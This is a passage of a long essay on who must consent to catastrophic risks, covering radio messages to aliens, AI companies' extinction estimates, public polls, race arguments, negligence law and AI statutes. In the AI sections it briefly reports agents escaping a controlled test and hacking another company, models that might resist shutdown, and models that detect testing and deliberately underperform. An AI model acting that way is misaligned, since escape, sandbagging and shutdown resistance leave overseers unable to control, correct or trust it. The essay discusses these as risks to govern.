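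Shostak objects to consultation because he does not know what would count as a decision. Fixed rules could define this. For example, an assembly drawn at random from many countries could hear both sides for a year and advise a UN committee, which would have to decide by majority vote before a deadline. If the committee missed the deadline, senders could go ahead, so nobody could block a message by prolonging the debate. A delay of a few years hardly matters for a message that will take 25,000 years to reach its target.

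Someone would still have to enforce the wait. Until governments pass laws, the people who run the most powerful transmitters could agree not to lend or rent them for messages sent outside the process, much as funders can refuse to pay for mirror bacteria. Cooper (2017), in *METI*, asks whether the weakness of recent messages leaves time to reach an agreement. It may, but Shuch's observation about affordable equipment suggests that more and more people will have to keep to the agreement.

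## Companies building advanced AI

The senders of radio messages have no evidence for estimating the danger. Nobody has good evidence about the danger from advanced AI either, but some of the people building it have offered estimates, and several of these estimates are 10% or higher.

### What the builders say

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* quotes their declaration that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability of extinction and commits the signatories to no specific action.

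Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were blunter in interviews. Häggström recalls that in 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", while Amodei put the risk at 10% to 25%.

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, manages something on other people's behalf and must put their interests first. This is stricter than a duty of care, and a trustee usually has to keep the beneficiaries informed. But OpenAI appointed itself to this role, and the charter gives humanity no way to remove it.

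In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". TechCentral.ie reports that two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Later that month The Standard carried a Reuters report in which Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

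At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer did not know whether the risk was 1%, 10% or 20%, and said that "none of these levels is remotely acceptable", according to The Indian Express. Dwyer added that companies should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control.

This standard is close to what Häggström demands, since it puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI has had trouble meeting it. In July its agents escaped from a controlled test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, and at first neither company knew. OpenAI can hardly have had an extremely strong case beforehand that those agents would stay under control, though the attack killed nobody and is weak evidence about extinction.

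Dwyer also told the council that the percentage matters less than OpenAI's commitment to safety. The court held the farmer with the smouldering hayrick liable even though he, too, was committed to safety. Outsiders need to see the safety case itself, preferably after somebody independent has checked it. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic refused to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release.

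### Are the warnings unscientific, or marketing?

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an AFP article. He thinks the situation is still controllable but wants governments to regulate. He is right about the numbers in one sense, because there is no record of past AI takeovers to count, whereas Lipsitch and Inglesby could start their estimate for virus laboratories from accident records. Hubinger and Nanda were reporting how worried they are, and their views may not be typical of their colleagues', since people who worry about AI are more likely to choose a job in AI safety.

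An unscientific 10% doesn't leave us with a scientific one in a million, though. Suppose you think there is only a 1% chance that people like Nanda are right about the 10%, and that if they are wrong there is no danger at all. The total risk is then:

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001.

That is a one-in-a-thousand risk, or 8 million expected deaths. For the risk to be one in a million, you would have to be 99.999% sure that they are wrong. Some people may be that sure, perhaps because they think sufficiently capable machines are impossible, but people can rarely justify so much confidence about a new technology.

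Unlike Pascal's mugger, the people giving these numbers know the systems well and can describe how a disaster might happen. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AFP that an AI that found humans in its way might spread new diseases or provoke a nuclear war by hacking into early warning systems. He stressed that such fears are not about current systems.

A more cynical explanation is that the warnings are good for business. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by asking for more research into harms that were already apparent. In his view, AI executives are cleverer, because they draw attention to a hypothetical apocalypse to make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. He points out that some executives, including Elon Musk,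 called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but that none of them observed it. AFP adds that sceptics see the warnings as a sales pitch to investors, because a product that might destroy the world sounds powerful.

Marketing may explain some of the companies' warnings about extinction. TechCentral.ie notes that Altman and Musk took part in a September gathering where the American government urged other countries to regulate AI lightly, which is odd for people who fear extinction. But marketing doesn't explain well why a researcher would give up his job. Coxon says executives tone down their fears in public and express them in private, and Häggström traces the concern to the founding of the companies, before they had much to sell.

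Even if AI companies issued their warnings as marketing, that would do little to excuse them. Executives who believe the warnings are knowingly running a terrible risk with other people's lives, and those who don't are frightening the public for profit. Either way, they owe people an honest account of what they think.

### When the risk is no longer tiny

At 10%, the expected number of deaths is 800 million, roughly ten times the death toll of the Second World War. Dwyer's 1% would still mean 80 million.

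Most of the objection that CERN's physicists could make doesn't apply to risks this high. Nobody has proposed a de minimis threshold, below which risks can be ignored, as high as one in ten. The argument for consultation also doesn't require multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. And while a minute of everybody's time is a lot to ask for a collider, it is almost nothing to ask for advanced AI.

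The disagreement between counting total deaths and counting each person's own risk also matters much less. Ex ante contractualism was the most permissive of the theories toward a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. At 10%, each person's risk is 100,000 times larger. The top of Amodei's range, 25%, is worse than one round of Russian roulette with a six-shooter. A person with a fatal illness might still accept those odds for the chance of a cure, but a healthy twenty-year-old could reasonably refuse.

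A builder who relies on the low-probability objection must first show that the probability is low. CERN published an argument that its collider's risk was low. The AI companies publish test results for particular models, but even with those results, their own staff put the probability of catastrophe far above the collider's.

### How much risk would you accept?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the largest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what came before the Big Bang. He admitted that his own might be as high as 2%.

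Some readers took this limit for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that it wasn't, but he also put the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction at about 2%. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured continuing "with extreme caution". His estimate leaves no margin for error, because any higher risk would exceed his limit.

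Häggström's point that 2% risks add up over successive releases is a warning against applying a Faust parameter to each new model separately. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of 34 releases ends in catastrophe is:

1 − 0.98<sup>34</sup> ≈ 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, or 50%.

OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models in September 2026, and if each did so every month, they would reach 34 releases in 17 months. If each release carried a 1% risk instead of 2%, the total risk would reach one half after about 69 releases instead of 34. Keeping the total risk for 34 releases within 2% would require a risk of no more than about 0.06% per release, or one in 1,700.

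The real risks are unlikely to be independent. Many releases are small upgrades that add little danger. If the main uncertainty is whether AI systems would ever turn against people, each harmless release is some evidence that they won't, and 50% is too high. But if Russell is right that current systems cannot do so, surviving them is little evidence about their successors. The evidence also has the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found in arguments from survival, since nobody would be around to record a failure. The calculation is best read as a warning about the rule, because a company that applied it consistently would never have a reason to stop.

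None of this refutes Aaronson, whose 2% was the risk he would accept in a single bargain. As he meant it, the 2% limits the combined risk from every company's models. No one currently tracks that total, and one reckless developer could use up the full 2%.

Faust staked his own soul in the legend, but a chief executive with Aaronson's preferences would be staking everyone else's life. Aaronson himself was only describing what he would prefer, and he was not in charge of releasing anything. People who badly want to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true may be unusually willing to gamble. If several builders can act alone, the one with the highest Faust parameter decides for the rest, just as the most optimistic owner of a transmitter does.

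When people ask what right companies have to release such models, Aaronson replies that nobody gave earlier inventors permission to introduce the printing press, cars or the internet, which all caused enormous upheavals. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants a vote on every disruptive product. It is less convincing for a technology whose makers think it might kill everyone, since Gutenberg had no reason to think that about the printing press.

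### What the companies have told people

The companies know more about their systems than anyone else, so a duty to inform the public depends heavily on whether their employees can speak. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter demanding a right to warn. The Independent's *OpenAI workers warn that AI could cause ‘human extinction’* reports that they wanted companies to stop punishing or silencing staff who raise the alarm. They wrote that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Shortly before, it had emerged that OpenAI made departing employees sign a permanent promise not to criticise it or lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and safety committee.

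Employees can use a hotline to warn management, which is useful, but the warning doesn't reach the people who bear the risk. Some employees have since bypassed their employers. In September 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, released videos in which current and former staff, including Nanda, speak directly to the public. One OpenAI engineer says that the companies are racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

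Anthropic wrote the fullest corporate warning for people buying its shares. It filed to sell stock to the public on 26 October 2026, and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risk factors. American law requires companies to list whatever might hurt an investment. Anthropic warned that advanced AI, without enough safeguards and oversight, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". One danger listed in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* is that a model might resist being shut down. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company also admitted that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee its safeguards.

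Anyone can read Anthropic's S-1, so it does inform the public to some extent, but it is a strange place to learn that a company might endanger your life. An investor who dislikes the risks can buy something else, while people who own no shares face the same danger without being offered a choice. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. Much of the text is about harm to the business, which is what such a filing is meant to disclose.

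Altman and Amodei also briefed the UN Security Council in September. The briefing reached governments whose citizens had heard little from either company, but it gave those governments no say in the companies' decisions.

### Consulted about what?

In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 ordinary Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, and OpenAI later surveyed people in several countries about how its models should behave. This is real consultation, because the answers could change the product. But it covers matters such as how a chatbot should handle a controversial topic, not the more important question of whether a company should build something much cleverer than the people it consults.

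In July 2026 more than 1,000 technology workers, including Amodei, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Prothom Alo reports that they asked the American government to support a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced systems. The signatories were mostly insiders. Their letter may lead to measures that protect the public, but they did not use it to seek the public's views.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous uses of technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there is broad scientific agreement that the work can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Of all these appeals, only this one would make the public's refusal final. It does not specify which public has to agree,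 how large a majority would count as strong, or who would hold the vote. The 2015 statement on messages to other civilisations left similar questions open when it demanded a worldwide consensus. Because no developer has to obey the Statement on Superintelligence, it records a demand for collective consent but does not obtain that consent.

### What the polls asked

Polls come closer to asking people directly, and their results depend a good deal on wording. Several have asked only about the speed of AI's progress. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% answered "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly" in February. An AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found almost the same in October.

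Other polls asked what companies should do. The table compares those from the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | People asked | Subject of the question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
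| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | How companies should develop superhuman AI, if at all | Never: 30%. Only once it is confirmed safe and controllable: 34%. As an ordinary business, or as fast as possible: 16% |
| Public First for Politico, in The Blaze | 2,064 US adults, 13 to 15 September 2026 | Whether to pause AI development | Pause: 48%. Continue: 31%. Don't know: 22% |
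| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 1,277 US adults, four days to 20 September 2026 | Whether a slowdown would be good or bad | Good: 55%. Bad: 13% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Which of four paces US companies should follow | Stop until their safety can be evaluated: 30%. Slow down: 47% |

Nearly half of respondents chose a pause when pollsters asked them to choose between pausing and continuing, but only 30% wanted to stop when Quinnipiac also offered slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not halt it. People can therefore quote polling figures to support either the claim that the public demands a halt or the claim that it is happy to continue.

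Only the Future of Life Institute's poll covered whether superhuman AI should be built at all. The institute takes a side in the argument, and respondents first read a description that mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks, but also that many researchers expect superhuman AI to follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. Of the same respondents, 67% thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it.

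The poll has some bearing on whether people know too little about AI to be consulted. Of those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. But one of the quiz's correct answers was that AI can already deceive people, so worried respondents were likely to score well anyway. By contrast, 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, so letting the builders decide alone would leave the decision to the group most willing to go ahead.

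American voters polled for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. They also thought companies should build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down. The second view is close to what Dwyer told the city council and to what 34% chose in the Future of Life Institute's poll. Much of the public and at least one of the companies therefore seem to agree on the condition, but they are more likely to disagree about who decides when a developer has met it. According to Quinnipiac, 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% want those companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows them down.

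These polls are good evidence that Americans have not agreed to the present course. But they cannot amount to consent or refusal, because respondents answered on a phone in a few minutes, while each member of the Cambridge board spent 100 hours. The respondents were also all American, and more than 95% of the people at risk live elsewhere. As of late October 2026, no company had asked the public whether it should build superhuman AI and promised to abide by the answer.

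### What waiting would cost

In Down To Earth, a psychologist sets out the main reasons developers give for carrying on. The simplest is that the benefits outweigh the risks, so every year of delay means more deaths.

History provides some support for this. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than a century to protect their business. The forceps could have saved women and babies who died during that time. Aaronson argues that the campaigners who made nuclear reactors slow and expensive to build in the 1970s and 1980s thought they were saving the world, but made it burn more coal and gas instead.

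The cost is easy to put into numbers, though the assumptions are guesses. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths. Each year of delay would then cost 20 million lives, and dividing by everyone alive gives:

20,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

If we count only people now living, a year's delay would be worth it as long as it lowered the chance of extinction by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who believes Nanda's 10% could easily think that an extra year of safety research would do that, but no delay could remove a quarter of a point from a total risk of 0.1%. The argument from lost benefits is therefore weakest for developers who give high estimates of the risk.

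The Chamberlens also knew that the instrument they withheld worked, whereas nobody yet knows whether a superhuman AI would cure diseases or do something else. Companies could delay building more powerful general systems while still selling existing models and building specialised tools for medicine, just as the mirror-life scientists would ban the organism but keep the useful molecules. Some people would still die who might have lived without the delay, and supporters of a pause ought to say so.

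### Learning safety by building

OpenAI releases a model, finds out what goes wrong, and makes the next one safer, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Down To Earth compares this to spaceflight, where engineers can study safety on the ground but cannot fully test a spacecraft without sending it to space.

The argument is respectable, and the history of recombinant DNA supports it. OpenAI also learned from the Hugging Face attack. AFP reports that the company halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, then resumed under tighter controls.

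But people can learn from their mistakes only if they survive them and the lessons apply to the next system. Häggström doubts the lessons will apply. Testers cannot try every situation a model will meet, and users have kept finding new abilities in models months after release. A capable enough model might also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. He says this makes safety testing circular, because testers can trust the results only if they already know the model does not deceive. He notes that in 2025 OpenAI listed deliberate underperformance among the abilities its safety framework did not yet test for.

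Building AI in order to learn about it is also a reason to go slowly, since a company with that aim would finish studying one model before training a stronger one. Yet Anthropic told investors that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Zvi says that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. A developer in such a race learns less than it could.

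### If one company stops, another will go ahead

Developers defend their work mainly by pointing to the race to build advanced AI. In 2026 Anthropic removed a promise to halt development if it could not control the risks. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would take the lead and everyone would be less safe.

A careful company could reduce the danger by staying in the race. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it stays in front and 15% if a careless company takes its place. Staying would then prevent 400 million expected deaths, and critics who want the company to stop would be asking it to avoid taking part in the danger even though more people would be likely to die. But this calculation omits the company's effect on its rivals. If competition makes the careless company rush, that company's risk might fall from 15% to 9% once the careful one stops, and stopping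 would be safer. Nobody has measured either effect, and a company with a fortune at stake is badly placed to judge them.

Häggström's history of the industry gives a reason to doubt the companies' judgement on this point. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders did not trust DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and of Musk's company xAI did not trust OpenAI. Each later group joined the race partly because it did not trust those already in it. There are now four companies in the race instead of one, and they can't all be the most responsible.

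Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they need each other's cooperation, because "they could just stop unilaterally". OpenAI's recent decisions partly support him. It paused its training in August, and in September it said it had held back a model more powerful than the one it had just launched. Both decisions were limited, since OpenAI kept selling its other models, but they show that a leading company can pause training or withhold a model without collapsing or waiting for a treaty.

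People often make the same argument about countries, with China as the careless rival. President Trump has said he does not want restrictions that leave America second to China. Häggström replies that China's leaders are unlikely to be more eager than America's to destroy the world. That removes one motive for racing, though each side may still underestimate the danger or suspect the other of cheating. Nuclear treaties faced similar suspicions, and Down To Earth says those treaties slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not end the risk of war.

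Competition therefore gives a company some reason to keep working while it pushes for rules that bind everyone, but no reason to keep the public uninformed about the danger. A company could publish its evidence of that danger, leaving out anything that would help an attacker or a competitor, and lose little of its lead. It could also commit in advance to stopping if named competitors agreed to the same inspections, which would show whether competition was really what kept it from stopping. Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction, according to Zvi. It will admit outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

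Dwyer's testimony goes further. Dwyer reportedly testified that no one should train a model without an extremely strong case that humans can control it, and the rule as reported has no exception for what competitors might do. If OpenAI means it, the company cannot justify training a model without such a case by arguing that its rivals might do the same.

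## What negligence law and statutes demand when a catastrophe is improbable

The rule Dwyer described to the city council binds nobody unless a legislature adopts it. Negligence law already applies to careless builders in the United States, Britain and other countries whose law descends from England's. Judges developed it from ordinary accidents, and it is awkward to apply to a disaster that is very unlikely and very large.

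### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to help him poison a town's water supply, and the residents sue the developer for negligence. They have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that they were harmed, and that the breach caused the harm.

The first is duty. The residents would say that the developer could foresee harm to people like them. The developer would answer that a criminal did the poisoning, which is sometimes a good defence. But *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if the operators' security was inadequate, and argues that AI companies should be too.

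The next element is breach, meaning that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have taken. An AI company can't excuse skipping a test just because its competitors skip it too. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

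The residents must also prove causation. If the criminal could have found the same instructions in a library, the residents will struggle to show that a more careful developer would have prevented the poisoning. Finally, they must have suffered damage, such as illness.

### Learned Hand's sum

The best-known way to decide how much care is reasonable comes from a case about a barge. On 3 January 1944 the man in charge of the *Anna C* left it at a Manhattan pier at five in the afternoon. About 21 hours later it broke loose, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close enough to save the barge, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

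In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He decided only that someone should have been aboard during working hours, and he made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

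For a one-in-a-million risk of killing eight billion people, with each life valued at $10 million, the right-hand side is:

8,000,000,000 × $10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $80,000,000,000.

A builder should therefore spend up to $80 billion to remove the risk. If the risk is one in a billion, the figure is $80 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation currently values a life at $14.2 million, and using that value would make both figures 42% higher. Economists base such values on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of a million people would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

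The $80 billion applies only to a precaution that removes the whole risk. One that removed a tenth of a one-in-a-billion risk would be worth $8 million, still enough for a very thorough independent review. At one in 10<sup>15</sup> per year, a risk that Kent thought too high for a collider, removing the danger for a year would be worth only $80. Under Hand's formula, much larger risks would be acceptable than under Kent's standard, at least if only people now alive are counted.

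At 10%, the chance that Nanda gave for AI, the same calculation gives $8 quadrillion, more than 60 times the world's annual economic output. Almost any effective precaution would be worth its cost, including not building the system. But the burden of not building it includes the good the system would have done, so a developer who expects AI to cure most diseases will put a huge number on the other side too. The formula clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it, and a judge would have no reliable figure for either side.

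### A cricket ball and a harbour fire

British judges have been reluctant to require precautions against every foreseeable danger. On 9 August 1947 a batsman hit a ball out of a cricket ground in Cheetham, Manchester, and it injured Bessie Stone in the road outside her house, nearly 100 yards away. Balls had reached the road about six times in 28 years, so the club could foresee that one might eventually hit somebody.

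In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords nevertheless decided that the club had not been negligent, because the risk was so small that a reasonable person could ignore it. Lord Porter said that "the existence of some risk is an ordinary incident of life". The ruling is still good law. Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021) reports that the English High Court reaffirmed it in November 2020.

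Stone's case is a very favorable precedent for a collider laboratory. But Lord Reid, one of the judges who decided it, later explained its limits in the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966), an appeal from Australia. In October 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Two days later the oil caught fire and damaged two ships under repair. The most likely explanation was that hot metal from a welder's torch had landed on something flammable floating in the oil.

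Furnace oil is very hard to light on water, and the trial judge had thought the danger too remote to count. Lord Reid and his colleagues disagreed. Lord Reid said that a reasonable person may dismiss a far-fetched danger but needs a valid reason to neglect a real one, however small. Expense can be such a reason. The ship's engineer had no valid reason, because the spill was illegal and wasted money, and stopping it would have "required no expense".

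Together, these cases support a position close to the one that made sense for colliders. A laboratory has little excuse for skipping a cheap safety review, but the losses from abandoning the machine might well justify accepting a minute risk.

Neither accident threatened more than a few people or ships, but English law also takes into account how serious an injury could be. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council*, decided a few months before Stone's case, the House of Lords held that an employer should have given goggles to a mechanic with one good eye, because an accident could blind him completely. By the same reasoning, a builder who endangers everyone should take precautions that would be excessive if only a few people were at risk.

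The harbour fire also shows how much a negligence claim depends on the evidence of foreseeability. The wharf's owners had sued over the same fire and lost in 1961, after the trial judge found that the crew could not have known the oil would burn. Lord Reid explained that the owners had been in an awkward position because their own manager had allowed the welding to resume. If the fire was foreseeable to the crew, it was probably foreseeable to him too, and under the law at the time that would have defeated their claim. AI companies have made foreseeability easier to prove against them, because a company that warned investors about existential risks could hardly tell a court that nobody had thought of them.

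### When there is nobody to pay, or not enough money

Damages are no use against a risk that never causes harm, or after a disaster that leaves no one to claim them. If people survive, they could claim damages, but there may not be enough money to pay them all.

If a company is worth $1 trillion and each life is valued at $10 million, damages for 100,000 deaths would take everything it has, and its owners would lose no more money if a billion people died. Even if somebody could collect after an extinction, a one-in-a-million risk of it would cost the owners an expected $1 million, compared with an expected loss of $80 billion under Hand's formula, so their financial incentive to be careful would be 80,000 times too weak.

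Nuclear power has a similar problem. Kierans and colleagues explain that since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has capped the American industry's liability for radiation accidents at the amount of insurance available to it. The arrangement helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit how much harm an accident can do.

### Making small accidents pay for large risks

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to address this gap. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. When an AI system causes a smaller, related accident, he would have the court add punitive damages for the larger disaster the developer also risked. Courts normally award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish and deter especially bad conduct.

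For example, suppose a release has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, which Hand's sum prices at $80 billion. It also has a one-in-ten chance of a smaller accident that comes from the same loss of control and does $100 million of damage. The smaller accident happens only one time in ten, so for the developer to face the full $80 billion on average, the court would have to award:

$80 billion ÷ 0.1 = $800 billion.

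An American court could not easily award such damages today, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional if they reach ten times the compensation. These would be 8,000 times the compensation. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, the award would be $800 million, or eight times the compensation, which is below that threshold. The limit therefore becomes a greater obstacle to these awards as the risk of extinction rises.

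Weil also wants strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities to which the law already applies this rule. A court would no longer have to decide which safety tests a reasonable developer would have run. According to a 2026 event notice from Harvard College, Weil's framework also includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance would make more money available to compensate victims, and an insurer that could face a large claim would have a reason to inspect the developer first.

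In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that most objections come from people who doubt either that AI is catastrophically dangerous or that his plan is politically possible. Even if both are true, a company might remove the small accidents that trigger punitive damages while leaving the larger danger in place, for instance by training a model not to misbehave in minor ways that customers would notice. Weil concedes this in a reply to a reader, but answers that the award should depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That principle is right, but a court would have to estimate this reduction as well as the probability of extinction, on which experts disagree enormously.

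Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the central problem directly. He has a point, since a developer who expects to pay damages has a reason to use safety knowledge that regulators lack. But if the first serious failure ends the world, no court will award damages. A developer who believes a failure would be that severe has little reason to fear liability, and only a rule enforced beforehand would help.

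### What American states require of AI developers

California nearly adopted such a rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill required developers to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm before releasing the models it covered (quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). This applied the negligence standard before anyone was hurt. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that developers would have to write "speculative fiction" about machines running amok, and the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would make AI business too risky. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

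Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must tell state officials about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who warn of it. A company with a weak framework can comply with SB 53 by publishing and following it, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state argue in court that the company's precautions were not good enough.

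New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version would have forbidden releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments brought the act much closer to California's disclosure law. The New York act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois requires audits, which are useful because a company describing its own precautions is likely to overstate them.

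Disclosure may still affect how much care a court expects. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary safety standards can carry legal weight, because American judges consider what is reasonable as well as what is common. If one developer's published framework includes a cheap and effective test, an injured person can ask why another developer left it out. But a developer that complies with disclosure laws still does not have to ask anyone whether it should build the model.

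### Does international law oblige governments to act?

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate the risk of extinction from AI, whatever their legislatures prefer. They start from the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment and development, says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Small island states had made the case more bluntly, saying "The proof, we fear, will kill us," in climate negotiations a year earlier.

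The argument also rests on the right to life, which human rights treaties protect. Governments must not kill people arbitrarily and must protect them from others. The United Nations Human Rights Committee says this duty to protect covers reasonably foreseeable threats even if nobody dies, and it has considered dangers that rising seas could pose in 10 to 15 years. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that a state can be responsible for serious environmental damage abroad that begins on its territory. On this view, a government whose companies might endanger everyone must license and supervise their work. Human rights law does not bind the companies directly.

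Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that there is respectable authority against several of these steps. Some scholars think the precautionary principle applies only to the environment, or that it permits governments to act but doesn't require them to. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of law. Druzin and colleagues would also like to make developers prove their products safe, since developers hold most of the evidence. But in its 2010 ruling on a dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to read the principle as reversing the burden of proof. In cases about protecting particular people, the European Court of Human Rights has required a "real and immediate" risk.

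The case for a duty to investigate the danger seems fairly strong, because a government can hardly protect people from a threat it refuses to study. It is much harder to argue that a government must stop AI development. Enforcement is also a problem. Most of the leading companies are American, and the United States ratified the main treaty on the right to life on terms that stop people from relying on it directly in American courts.

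Druzin and colleagues discuss *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), in which the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to seriously assess certain industrial risks and tell the public about them. A government that knew of a catastrophic danger and kept quiet might face a similar complaint, at least in Europe.

### Laws that require officials to ask first

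Environmental law goes further than disclosure by sometimes requiring officials to hear from the public before they decide. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. Agencies have traditionally published a draft of their study and invited comments.

From 1986, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality required federal agencies to consider catastrophic effects even when their probability was low, provided that the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and was not pure conjecture. This was a sensible way to separate a danger like strangelets from an invented one. In 2025, the council withdrew all its regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act, including this rule. The Act still requires agencies to study reasonably foreseeable effects, but they now follow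 their own procedures, so how they treat a remote catastrophe depends more on the agency.

Even the old rule would have missed most private AI development, because the Act applies to federal actions and a company can train a model with its own money. It also would not have stopped an agency that had studied the risks properly. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* quotes the Supreme Court's view that the Act forbids "uninformed" decisions but not "unwise" ones. Still, having to answer questions can improve a safety case. Legal Planet credits an unsuccessful lawsuit under the Act with pushing CERN to produce a fuller report on its collider.

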